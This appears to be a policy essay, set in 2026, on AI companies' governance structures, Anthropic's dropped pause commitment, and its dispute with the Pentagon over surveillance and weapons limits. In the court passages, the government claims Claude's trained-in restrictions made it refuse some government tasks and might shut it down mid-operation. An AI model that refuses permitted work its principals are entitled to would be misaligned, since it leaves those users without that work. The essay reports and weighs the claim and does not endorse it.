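On 10 November 2026 Anthropic told investors that it had met its threshold for automated AI research. It based this decision on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, according to the filing quoted in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026). Roughly, the threshold requires AI to be a plausible cause of a doubling in the pace of progress, and further acceleration to be likely. Doubling means making two years' progress in one. If models would normally become nine times as powerful in a year, by a measure that combines computing power and efficiency, the doubled pace would make them 81 times as powerful.

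Under the old policy, Anthropic would have needed protection against state-backed thieves at about this point. Karnofsky wrote in February that he saw no plausible way to achieve this in time without a pause, possibly lasting years, or something close to a pause. He added that the company's leaders thought they might well cross such thresholds within two years. Anthropic therefore withdrew the promise when it already knew it might soon have to keep it. The comparison is inexact because the company had redefined the threshold several times and did not think its newest released model had met it.

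The announcement also supports Karnofsky's claim about pressure. Once crossing the line no longer meant stopping, Anthropic relied on forecasts to declare that it had crossed the line, without waiting for proof. But Zinner found no separate public announcement of the decision, and the filing did not identify which future models the company had in mind.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published five days before the filing, the outside reviewer METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. But METR thought it plausible that the company had crossed the threshold by then. According to Zinner, Anthropic had publicly reported an acceleration of less than a factor of two, and METR calculated 1.97 from the figures in the private version of the Risk Report. Most of the researchers involved at both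 organisations still leaned towards thinking that the company had not crossed the threshold in July.

The review was a real gain in openness, and Anthropic allowed it before its own rules required one. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the reviewers found most informative, which the company said was to avoid helping other developers speed up. That concern is reasonable, but the public still has to trust either Anthropic or METR.

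Then, on 30 November, Anthropic did pause, delaying training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. It said it might extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January. It was also moving more than 100 people from building models to safety and security work. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the company's shares rose about 7% when the market opened. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) described the decision as a pause in the general release of new advanced models.

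The rise in the share price suggests that investors did not expect a short pause to ruin the company, but it is weak evidence of how they would react to the pause of several years that Karnofsky feared. Anthropic also chose the length of the delay and can end it at any time. A binding rule would have given it less freedom to do either.

### Competition or faulty design?

Anthropic and Karnofsky emphasize different reasons for the change. In its policy, Anthropic attributes it to a collective action problem, meaning competition among developers. Karnofsky says it was "first and foremost" about correcting design flaws.

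The flaws were real, and even the harshest critic agrees about one of them. This commenter had been telling Anthropic employees for some time that they could not protect their models from state-backed hackers and would end up changing the rule. The RAND Corporation, a research institute, has described the strictest level of security for model weights as "currently not possible". Some evidence also suggests that more realistic goals work. Anthropic aimed to find jailbreaks at least as well as all the participants in its reward programme for outside hackers combined. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that it met this goal in October, almost three months early, though the company graded the result itself.

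But a promise to pause until a safeguard is in place is not necessarily a mistake if the safeguard is unachievable, though the pause will be long. Karnofsky accepts that slowing down might be right for Anthropic if it could be sure the rest of the industry would do the same, so he found a long pause unacceptable because of rivals. Competition also created the pressure to deny reaching a threshold, since a pause would have hurt Anthropic much less without it. Bad design explains why Anthropic rewrote its vague security standards and set itself goals it could meet, but competition better explains why it removed the pause.

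Anthropic could have kept a smaller promise. Williams and Freund suggest minimum spending or staffing for safety goals, and a rule that the board must approve the release of very capable models. The November delay suggests the company could also manage a short pause of fixed length at each threshold. The closest it has come is a trial in which it will wait 14 days before using a much more powerful model to help build the next one. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days.

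## Can a company's legal structure protect its mission?

A legal structure can stop investors from forcing a company to abandon its mission, but it can't make staff and suppliers cooperate. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, employees and Microsoft got the decision reversed in five days. Anthropic has given a trust the right to choose most of its directors, but there is no public evidence that the trust has changed a decision about a product. The clearest effect of either company's structure came in 2025, when OpenAI's charitable status allowed two state attorneys general to set conditions on its restructuring.

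### Amoral drift and the defences against it

The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales use the term "amoral drift" for the tendency of companies to lose their social aims under pressure for profit. In 2017 they explained how this can happen even when shareholders care about society. Suppose a manufacturer's shares are worth $100 each while it treats its waste, and a bidder who plans to dump the waste offers $110. Someone who owned the whole company might refuse, because she would feel responsible for the pollution. Someone who owns one share in a million knows that refusing would cost her $10 and almost certainly change nothing, so she sells. Other shareholders reason the same way, and the bidder wins even if most of them would have preferred that the company keep treating its waste.

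The Harvard Law Review's *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025) explains that directors who fear a takeover bid may have their company start polluting before one arrives, to raise the share price and keep their jobs. Many directors also believe they have a legal duty to maximise shareholder value, so a company can drift from its mission even without a bid.

A company can try to protect its mission by becoming a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must by law balance profit against a stated public purpose. Delaware, where OpenAI and Anthropic are both registered, also requires these directors to consider the people whom the company's conduct materially affects. This is close to a duty to consider externalities, but the people affected cannot sue to enforce it. Only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue, and courts rarely second-guess directors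 who acted carefully and had no conflict of interest.

The same deference already protects directors of ordinary companies when they spend money on social aims. If a safety test would cost a public benefit corporation $30 million more than it saved, the directors could run the test or skip it.

The legal form matters more when someone tries to buy the company. In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), the law professor Stavros Gadinis argues that Elon Musk's takeover offer for Twitter was so high that the directors' duties to shareholders would have obliged them to accept it, even if they had thought him the wrong owner. The directors of a public benefit corporation could have considered more than the price.

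A stronger defence is a mission guardian, a person or body that can overrule investors to protect a company's public purpose. OpenAI's guardian is the board of its nonprofit, and Anthropic's is the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

### OpenAI's early promises

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit funded by donations. It had no shareholders, and its directors had a legal duty to serve its charitable purpose of developing AI that would benefit the public.

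In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI promised to help a safety-conscious rival build artificial general intelligence if the rival was close to succeeding. The Charter gave "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger. OpenAI kept the right to judge those odds and to decide whether a rival's values were good enough. There is no public sign that it has ever acted on the promise, although its closest competitors include Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded with safety as their stated aim.

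Donations could not pay for ever larger models, so in 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary under the nonprofit's control. It told investors to think of their money "in the spirit of a donation" and said they would get no rights to artificial general intelligence itself. Their profits were capped at up to 100 times what they put in, and anything above the cap would go to the nonprofit. The cap was so high that, at the full 100 times, Microsoft's $13 billion could have earned $1.3 trillion before reaching it.

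In July 2023 OpenAI pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to a new team, which would spend four years working out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. The amount was fixed, so if OpenAI's computing power increased tenfold, the team's share would be only 2% of the new total.

Even so, Fortune reported in May 2024, citing people familiar with the team's work, that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for computing power and had never come close to providing the 20%. OpenAI had dissolved the team that month, after both its leaders resigned, and moved the remaining members to other groups. It may have spent more on similar research since then, but it has published no figures that would let outsiders check. The nonprofit's legal control did not help, because the pledge was only an announcement that nobody outside the company had a right to enforce.

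### Five days in November 2023

On Friday 17 November 2023 the nonprofit's board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025) describes what followed. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, lost his position as chairman and quit the same day. By Saturday, investors and employees were pressing the board to take both men back. On Sunday the board appointed its second interim chief executive in three days. On Monday Microsoft said it would hire Altman and Brockman to lead a new research group, and most of OpenAI's staff threatened to follow them unless the directors reinstated the pair and resigned. Altman was back by Wednesday. Of the four directors who had removed him, only Adam D'Angelo kept his seat.

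More than 90% of the staff sided against the board. Fan and Nguyen count nearly 670 signatures from a staff of 700, while the Harvard legal scholars Fried and Reiter, in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, count 700 from a staff of 770.

OpenAI's board had the legal right to dismiss Altman, but it could not run the company without researchers or computers. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* uses the term "superstakeholders" for employees and suppliers whom a company cannot replace and who also hold large stakes in its future profits. OpenAI's structure was designed to limit pressure from shareholders, but the pressure after the dismissal came from its staff and from Microsoft, which supplied its computing power. Staff had been expecting to sell some of their shares at a price that valued the company at $80 billion, up from $29 billion earlier in the year, and investors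 began to pull out of the sale after the dismissal. Altman had once said that losing Microsoft's servers would effectively paralyse OpenAI.

Money may not have been the employees' only motive. In their letter they accused the board of incompetence and of undermining the mission, and the board had given them little reason to think otherwise. It offered no examples of Altman's lack of candour and did not mention safety in its announcement. Helen Toner, one of the directors who lost their seats, later said the board had acted to make OpenAI better able to achieve its mission. The board needed the staff's support and might have kept more of it by saying so at the time.

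If owning shares leads employees to oppose the mission, a company could pay them differently. The Harvard Law Review analysis considers giving staff more shares when the company meets safety goals and fewer when it has accidents. But whoever measures safety would then control everyone's pay, and research on ordinary companies has found that executives nearly always meet the social targets in their pay deals. Such awards also usually depend on about three years of results, but some dangers may take longer to appear.

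The company could instead raise money through loans that penalise it for abandoning its mission, and use the cash to pay staff and suppliers. One proposed kind of loan carries low interest but turns into shares if the founders give up their social aims, which would reduce the value of existing shares. Enough lenders willing to accept low returns for the sake of society would be hard to find, and OpenAI had already found too few donors.

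### The attorneys general and the 2025 restructuring

In December 2024 OpenAI announced a plan to turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation that would run the business. The nonprofit would receive a "significant" stake but lose control. State attorneys general are responsible for protecting charitable assets, so OpenAI needed the attorneys general of Delaware and California not to object. In May 2025, after talks with both, OpenAI said the nonprofit would stay in control.

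OpenAI completed the restructuring on 28 October 2025. The attorneys general had obtained several conditions:

- On safety and security, the company's directors must consider only the mission and ignore the interests of shareholders.
- A safety committee of the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, can order changes to a model or stop its release.
- The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, sits on the Foundation's board but not on the company's.
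- OpenAI must give the attorneys general advance notice of major changes in how it is governed.

The Foundation also appoints all the company's directors and can veto major transactions. These formal powers are stronger than any that Anthropic's trust has. But Fried and Reiter note that the Foundation appointed all but one of its own directors to the company's board, so nearly everyone who might have to overrule the company also helps to run it. Studies of foundation-owned companies, which are common in several European countries, suggest that some separation between foundation and company helps to keep managers from pursuing profit alone.

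OpenAI gave up two of its 2019 limits in the restructuring. It replaced the profit cap with ordinary shares, of which the Foundation received about 26% and Microsoft about 27%. This gives the Foundation more money if OpenAI does moderately well, but probably less if OpenAI becomes so dominant that its profits would have far exceeded the cap. OpenAI designed the cap for that second outcome. It also agreed that Microsoft's rights to its technology, which run until 2032, would cover models built after OpenAI reaches artificial general intelligence. OpenAI said it could not raise enough money under the old terms. That may be true, but it is also how amoral drift works, since OpenAI kept the limits while it was small and they barely constrained it, then dropped them when they got in the way.

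### Musk's lawsuit

Elon Musk helped fund OpenAI's original nonprofit and later founded a rival, xAI. In 2024 he sued OpenAI and Altman, alleging they had betrayed the nonprofit's mission by working with Microsoft to make money from its technology. A jury rejected the $150 billion suit in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*).

OpenAI won, but the verdict didn't prove that it had been faithful to its mission. Musk had to establish specific legal claims of his own, and a company can defeat such claims without showing that it served the public. Under Delaware law, donors can't enforce the duties of a charity's directors, which is generally left to the attorney general and the directors themselves.

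In February 2025 Musk had also led a group that offered to buy OpenAI for $97.4 billion, and OpenAI refused. The nonprofit's directors had no duty to accept the highest bid, but the refusal is weak evidence that the structure protected the mission. Investors had valued OpenAI at $157 billion a few months earlier, so directors who cared only about money could have refused too.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

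Anthropic became a public benefit corporation and, in 2023, announced a trust to watch over its board. The trustees have no financial stake in the company. They serve one-year terms and elect their own successors, though Anthropic's board chose the first five. The trust owns special Class T shares, which pay nothing but let it elect and remove certain directors. Under the 2024 rules, the trust could elect three of the five directors starting eight months after Anthropic had raised $6 billion.

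By October 2026 the board had seven seats, and the trust was entitled to fill four of them, a majority. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (2026), by a forum writer known as loops, one of the trust's directors resigned in May, and the trustees had not replaced him by early October, about five months later. That left three directors the trust had chosen and three it had not, and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could normally break a tie.

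The trustees' influence comes mainly through those appointments. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that they have no authority over daily management or strategy. Anthropic must warn them before it takes certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. Its safety policy also requires their approval for some decisions, but the company can rewrite that policy.

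It is less clear who would act if the trustees neglected their job. A normal trust has beneficiaries who can sue, but Anthropic's has a purpose instead of beneficiaries. Anthropic's legal advisers say that the company and large, long-standing groups of shareholders can enforce the trust's terms. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* notes that this arrangement is flawed because shareholders might sue trustees who cost them money but would be unlikely to sue trustees who let the company do something dangerous and profitable.

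A large enough majority of shareholders can also end the trust and dismiss the directors it appointed, a power Fried and Reiter call a "kill switch". The forum writer found no such power in Anthropic's certificate of incorporation and concluded that it must be in the trust agreement. That agreement was not public in early October, so outsiders knew the power existed but not exactly how it worked.

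### What the share sale gave founders and the public

In November 2026 Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion by selling shares to the public, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, describes who would control the company.

| Class of share | Main holders | Votes | Share of profits |
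|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public and the founders | One per share, but never more than 49.9% in total | Yes |
| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires | Yes |
| F (one share) | A company belonging to the seven founders | 50.1% on general matters | No |
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the board | No |
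| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No |

Public shareholders get a claim on Anthropic's profits but almost no say. Anthropic tells them that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of any vote. The founders own about 240 million Class A shares each, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. Together, their shares make up roughly a tenth of the company. Each founder has pledged to give away 80% of their stake, but the founders would keep their 50.1% of the vote even after doing so.

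This prevents amoral drift by the route Hart and Zingales described, because a bidder could buy every share on the market and still not control Anthropic. The arrangement also makes the mission depend heavily on seven people. If most of them can't agree on how to use their special share, its votes follow those of the Class A shareholders. A dispute among the founders over whether to give up profit for safety could therefore leave the decision to investors.

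The special share disappears after 90 days with fewer than three founders still at the company. The trust's share has no end date, so the trust would then be the main check on investors. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) expects the trust to run Anthropic from that point, but describes it as a body for good governance rather than AI safety. None of its four current trustees has made a career in AI research; they are a global health executive, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a physicist.

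Until then, on Mowshowitz's reading, the founders and employees can together overrule the trust. Employees helped defeat OpenAI's board in 2023, and Anthropic's employees also own valuable shares. They may care more about safety than OpenAI's did, since many joined the company for that reason. But if they want to move away from the mission, a trust they can help overrule offers little protection.

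### Can guardians do too much?

Most critics fear that guardians will be too weak. Fried and Reiter argue that guardians can also be too strong, and may hurt both the investors and the mission, because they answer to nobody and lose nothing when they make a mistake.

Their precedent is the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's. When the consumer goods company Unilever bought it in 2000, Unilever agreed to independent directors who chose their own successors and could overrule it to protect the brand's social mission. In July 2021 those directors announced, against Unilever's wishes, that Ben & Jerry's would not renew the licence of the company that sold its ice cream in Israel. They considered those sales contrary to the mission. Boycotts and lawsuits followed, and several American states sold their investments in Unilever. In 2022 Unilever gave the Israeli company everything it needed to sell the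 ice cream there permanently, so the directors' decision had the opposite of its intended effect.

Fried and Reiter see the same pattern at OpenAI. The board nearly wiped out the investors' stakes, lost its own seats, and may have made the company less safe, because several safety-minded researchers later left to start competing firms. Fried and Reiter therefore think future companies should copy Anthropic and let investors dismiss the guardians.

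Two failures are weak evidence for a general rule, and some of the damage had other causes. Fried and Reiter connect the dispute with the resignation of Unilever's chief executive and the loss of billions in market value, but Unilever also failed in a £50 billion bid for another company's consumer health business during that period. They count Mira Murati among the safety-minded people who left OpenAI, although she had signed the letter demanding Altman's return. They also judge the kill switch mainly by whether it prevents a crisis, but it has a drawback for people outside the company, because investors will most want to remove a guardian when it is protecting others at the investors' expense.

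Guardians can also influence a company without winning every dispute. Suppose a plan would earn a company $100 million, but a public dispute with its guardians would cost $400 million even if the managers won. The managers will drop the plan if they think the chance of such a dispute is above 25%. Ben & Jerry's offers some support for this. For about two decades, its directors and Unilever settled their disagreements in private, and the directors may have won some of them.

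Guardians' threats to fight managers work only if the managers believe them. After what happened at OpenAI in 2023, any guardian knows that a fight could destroy the company and end with its own removal. Fried and Reiter expect the kill switch to discourage Anthropic's trustees from fighting. Outsiders also can't tell a guardian whose threats work from one that never objects, because they see no public fight in either case.

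### Which decisions have changed?

OpenAI's structure has demonstrably changed one major decision, the plan to remove the nonprofit's control. The nonprofit's own directors had supported that plan. The attorneys general could insist on conditions, but only because OpenAI had started as a charity.

The evidence that legal structure affects product decisions is much weaker. In 2026 OpenAI delayed one model and cancelled another, citing its safety framework and test results for both decisions. Outsiders cannot tell whether the Foundation's committee played a part. The board's one open attempt to use its power, Altman's dismissal, failed.

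In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. Its trust did not prevent this, though the trustees may have agreed that the promise was a mistake. There is no public case of the trust's appointed directors overruling Amodei. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, but an ordinary company could have held back Claude Mythos too, because courts would probably have treated that as a business decision.

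Anthropic's new shareholders could not have voted to stop its November pause, which came eleven days after the shares began trading. But the share price rose, so they may not have wanted to. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told ABC News that the real test will come if the public benefit becomes costly.

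## What happens to ethical limits when the customer is the military?

AI developers have dropped most of their limits on military use. Between 2024 and 2026, OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic and Google all opened their models to military work that their earlier rules had prohibited. Google's pledge not to build weapons lasted less than seven years. In February 2026, Anthropic refused to allow two military uses of its models, and it has not changed its position since. The US government responded by trying to cut the company off from federal agencies and defence contractors, and two courts have reached different conclusions about whether the government could do so.

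The people a military system is used to watch or target have no part in its sale, so harm to them is an externality. Most also cannot vote in the country that buys it.

### Google and Project Maven

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to analyse drone video with AI, because the military was collecting far more footage than its analysts could watch. Google supplied image-recognition software that flagged objects such as vehicles for analysts to examine. Google described the work as non-offensive, but analysts can also use drone footage to find targets.

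More than 3,000 employees signed a letter in spring 2018 asking Google to leave the business of war, and about a dozen resigned. On 1 June Google told its staff that it would finish the contract but not renew it in 2019. A week later it published its AI Principles, promising not to build weapons, or surveillance tools that violated international norms. It said it would still work with armed forces in areas such as cybersecurity and search and rescue.

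Google's weapons ban covered technology whose "principal purpose" was to injure people. Software that labels objects in a video arguably has a different principal purpose, so Google could have taken on another project like Maven without violating the ban.

Google told employees that the contract was worth about $9 million, though internal emails obtained by reporters suggested it could grow to $250 million a year. Even $250 million was about 0.2% of the parent company's revenue in 2018. In October Google also dropped out of bidding for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion over ten years, partly because it could not be sure the work would fit its principles. It also lacked some required security certifications, so it might not have won.

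Maven continued without Google. The data company Palantir became its main software supplier.

### The bans come off

Google deleted the promises about weapons and surveillance in February 2025. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior Google executive, explained the change by saying that there was a global competition for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead. They wanted companies and governments that share democratic values to work together on AI that supports national security. In the new principles, Google promises human oversight and respect for international law and human rights, but does not name any use it will always refuse.

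These reasons explain why Google wanted to work with democratic governments, which the old principles already allowed, but not why it had to drop the ban on weapons altogether instead of narrowing it. Google's rivals had already relaxed their own rules.

| Developer | Earlier rule | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | No "military and warfare" uses | Removed the phrase in January 2024 but kept a ban on developing weapons; agreed to work on anti-drone systems with the arms maker Anduril that December |
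| Meta | No military use of its Llama models | Made an exception for US agencies and their contractors in November 2024 |
| Anthropic | One usage policy for all customers | Made exceptions for selected government agencies from mid-2024; by January 2026 it allowed the Pentagon to use Claude for offensive hacking |
| Google | No weapons, and no surveillance that violated international norms | Removed both promises in February 2025 |

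By the end of July 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI each had a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million.

The companies justify this work mainly by arguing that democracies need AI to defend themselves against governments that will use it without scruple. Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, calls using AI to defend democracies a matter of "existential importance". He says Anthropic gave up several hundred million dollars in revenue by refusing to serve firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party. A developer that refuses all military work may also leave it to a less careful one. But every developer can make that argument, just as each can argue that pausing alone would achieve nothing.

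### The two uses Anthropic refused

Anthropic was the first leading developer to put its models on the government's classified networks. In autumn 2025 it began discussing a wider deployment with the Pentagon. According to the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its usage restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped all but its restrictions on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare.

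Amodei considers mass domestic surveillance incompatible with democratic values, and says some of it is legal only because the law has not caught up with AI. The government can buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could assemble them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. His main objection to fully autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets with no human involved, is that today's models are too unreliable. He says such weapons may one day be critical to national defence, and that the Pentagon turned down Anthropic's offer to help make them more reliable.

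The surveillance limit protects only Americans. Anthropic supports lawful foreign intelligence work, so people in other countries have no similar protection.

On 24 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would label it a "supply chain risk", a designation meant for suppliers that might sabotage military systems. He also raised the possibility of forcing Anthropic to supply Claude under the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry. Amodei pointed out that Hegseth was treating Claude as both a danger to national security and essential to it. Amodei refused on 26 February, writing that Anthropic could not agree "in good conscience", and offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

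The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon and some others up to six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could have commercial dealings with Anthropic. The formal designation that followed was narrower. Amodei (2026) told customers in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that it covered the use of Claude in military contracts and left contractors free to use it for other work. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received the formal letter, the Pentagon's negotiator was still emailing Amodei about a contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

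### Two courts disagree

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge each designation in a different court. Judge Rita Lin of the Northern District of California blocked the government's measures in March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. She found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism. She set aside one designation, stopped agencies from carrying out Trump's order and rejected Hegseth's ban on dealings with contractors.

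On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term the department considered essential, not for its views on regulation.

The conflict comes partly from the wording of the laws. The law in Lin's case concerns sabotage or subversion by "an adversary", while the law in the Washington case covers manipulation by "any person", which more easily includes an American company with a safety policy. But the judges also disagreed about the government's motive, which the difference in wording doesn't explain.

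They also emphasised different facts about the technology. The government had warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Lin found it undisputed that Anthropic can't reach, change or switch off a model once the Pentagon has installed it. Katsas stressed that Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, and that these had stopped it from doing some tasks for government users. Both can be right, since a model can refuse a task without anyone intervening from outside. However, the refusals the government cited in Lin's court involved a public health agency using the ordinary commercial version of Claude. Lin also noted that the Pentagon and its cloud suppliers test each new model before using it, and that the government had conceded Claude was no riskier than other AI models of its kind.

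On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Its supporters include the former CIA director Leon Panetta, according to Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*. The case was still pending in mid-November, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicts that the full court will agree, because it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the government since 2018. Meanwhile, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' military work, but Lin's ruling protects Anthropic's other business with the government.

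### What OpenAI and Google accepted

As Hegseth's deadline approached, hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees signed an open letter titled "We Will Not Be Divided". They said the Pentagon was trying to get each company to give in by making it fear that the other would. They asked their leaders to stand together and refuse the two uses that Anthropic had refused. The employees were trying to create what Askell and colleagues call "high trust", each firm's confidence that its rivals will also be careful.

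OpenAI signed an agreement for classified work on the day of the deadline. In *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), the company says it has the same two limits as Anthropic and a third, on high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scores. But the contract allows use for "all lawful purposes", and its wording on weapons is weaker than that summary suggests. It bars the AI from controlling autonomous weapons by itself only where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The Pentagon directive cited in the contract calls for testing and human judgment but does not ban such weapons.

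The first version of the surveillance clause forbade only "unconstrained" monitoring of Americans' private information. After criticism, OpenAI and the Pentagon added on 2 March that the military must not "intentionally" use the system for domestic surveillance of Americans. The addition covers tracking people through personal data bought from companies, which was Amodei's main example. The Pentagon also agreed that intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency would need a separate contract. This is a real limit, although the word "intentionally" leaves some room for dispute.

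OpenAI relies on technical controls as well as the contract. It runs the models on cloud servers, can update the classifiers that check how the military uses them, and involves its own security-cleared staff. It argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on the device itself. That may be true of a drone that has lost its connection, but a model in a data centre could still choose targets for a weapon that is online. Even so, OpenAI could detect some violations with these controls that Anthropic would never have seen. Anthropic's limits in its Pentagon work were purely contractual, and it could neither monitor how the military used Claude nor enforce the limits technically.

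Amodei called OpenAI's protections "safety theater" in a message to staff that leaked to the press. He later apologised for its tone. OpenAI said it had told the government that Anthropic should not be labelled a supply chain risk, and had asked it to offer every developer the same terms.

Google has not published its agreement for classified work, but The Information, a technology news site, reported in April 2026 that the agreement allows any lawful government purpose. It reportedly says that the military should not use Google's AI for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but gives Google no right to veto lawful military decisions. A company that has no veto and sees little of the classified work would find it hard to enforce such limits.

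### The strike on a school in Minab

On 28 February, the day after Trump's order, the United States and Israel began bombing Iran. A strike hit a girls' school in the southern town of Minab, and Iranian officials said more than 150 people died, most of them children. The New York Times reported in March that a preliminary US military inquiry had found American forces responsible. The school had once been part of the naval base next to it, and officers had apparently relied on outdated information about the building.

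The Washington Post reported that the US military was using Claude for targeting in the campaign that killed these children. The military used it through Palantir's Maven system, a product of the programme that Google had left. The system had suggested hundreds of targets and ranked them by importance. No public evidence shows that Claude selected the school or that an accurate model would have prevented the strike.

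Amodei did not mention Minab in his public statement five days later, but he took a general position that covers it. He said that operational decisions belong to the military, that no private company should be involved in them, and that Anthropic's only concerns were its two exceptions. He also promised to keep supplying Claude at nominal cost for as long as the transition required, so that troops would not lose important tools "in the middle of major combat operations".

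This answer is consistent, but it shows how little the two limits cover. If a person approved the target, the strike did not involve a fully autonomous weapon, and Anthropic would have had no objection to Claude's part in it. Amodei's argument about reliability is harder to confine to autonomous weapons. An officer approving hundreds of targets in a short time may be unable to check each one properly, and human approval then protects civilians much less than it is supposed to. A limit on how many targets an officer may approve in an hour might have protected people in Iran more than a ban on using Claude to run fully autonomous weapons, which the military was not yet doing.

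### Who should set the limits?

The government argues that elected officials and the law should decide how the military fights, and that a supplier with its own rules takes part of that decision away from them. Its negotiator, Emil Michael, said Anthropic had expected the Pentagon to call it in real time for permission to make an exception. A commander under attack can't wait for that permission. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported that the court's majority found it "deeply sobering" that an overly constrained model might shut down and cause an operation to fail.

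In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, Thayer (2026) accepts that a company may "criticize the government and decline its business". He objects to a supplier staying in a critical system while keeping control over lawful uses. Anthropic's preferred outcome fits that description fairly well, although the company also offered to leave.

This is a good argument for buying from someone else but a much weaker one for punishing the supplier. Both sides in Lin's court agreed that the Pentagon could choose its own suppliers, and Hegseth had told Anthropic that he had many other vendors who raised no such concerns. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), published by the CCIA, a technology trade association, criticises the appeals ruling for leaving other contractors unsure what might get them excluded.

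The democratic objection becomes stronger if developers act together. When one company sets two limits, the government still has plenty of alternatives. If every capable developer had refused the same uses, as the employees' letter asked, a few companies would in effect have set national policy on surveillance and weapons. Congress could settle the matter by writing such limits into law, which would bind every supplier and the Pentagon.

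### Why Google's pledge lapsed and Anthropic's limits held

| | Google in 2018 | Anthropic in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What did it cost? | A $9 million contract that might have grown, and perhaps a chance at a much larger one | A contract worth up to $200 million, some other customers, and possibly billions if the full ban had taken effect |
| Would profit alone have led to it? | Quite possibly, because staff were resigning | Probably not, though it brought good publicity |
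| Did it last under pressure? | Until February 2025 | Yes, for nine months so far |
| Could outsiders check? | Partly, because the wording was loose and some contracts were secret | They could check the refusal but not how the military used Claude |

Anthropic's direct loss was small, because the contract was worth at most $100 million a year and the company's annual revenue was running at about $14 billion. The larger cost came from the government's reaction. The Northern District of California recorded that one partner with a multimillion-dollar contract replaced Claude in its work for a federal agency, and that more than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic, worried about the designation. The company expected the full ban to cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. That figure in the court's record is a forecast, although Reuters described Anthropic as saying it had already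 lost billions. Lin's order in March stopped most of the ban before it could do that much damage.

Anthropic also gained from the dispute. Claude became the most downloaded free iPhone app in the United States the day after Trump's order, and the government told the court that the company's valuation had risen. But Amodei could not have counted on either when he refused. The government had just made a specific threat that it had the power to carry out, so his refusal is stronger evidence of concern than Google's decision to let a small contract expire.

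Google's pledge depended on conditions that changed. The company made it under pressure from its staff in 2018, when the military market for AI was small. By 2025 that market was far larger, Google's rivals had entered it, and the war in Ukraine had made defence work more respectable. The pledge was also only a statement on Google's website, so the company could delete it without breaking a contract or asking anyone's permission.

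Anthropic wrote its limits into its terms with the Pentagon, and Amodei defended them in public just before the deadline, so backing down would have been obvious and embarrassing. Anthropic had also agreed to nearly everything else the Pentagon asked for. Refusing the rest therefore lost it very little business until the government punished it, whereas a ban like Google's would have kept it out of a larger share of defence work each year.

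## What happens when engagement conflicts with wellbeing?

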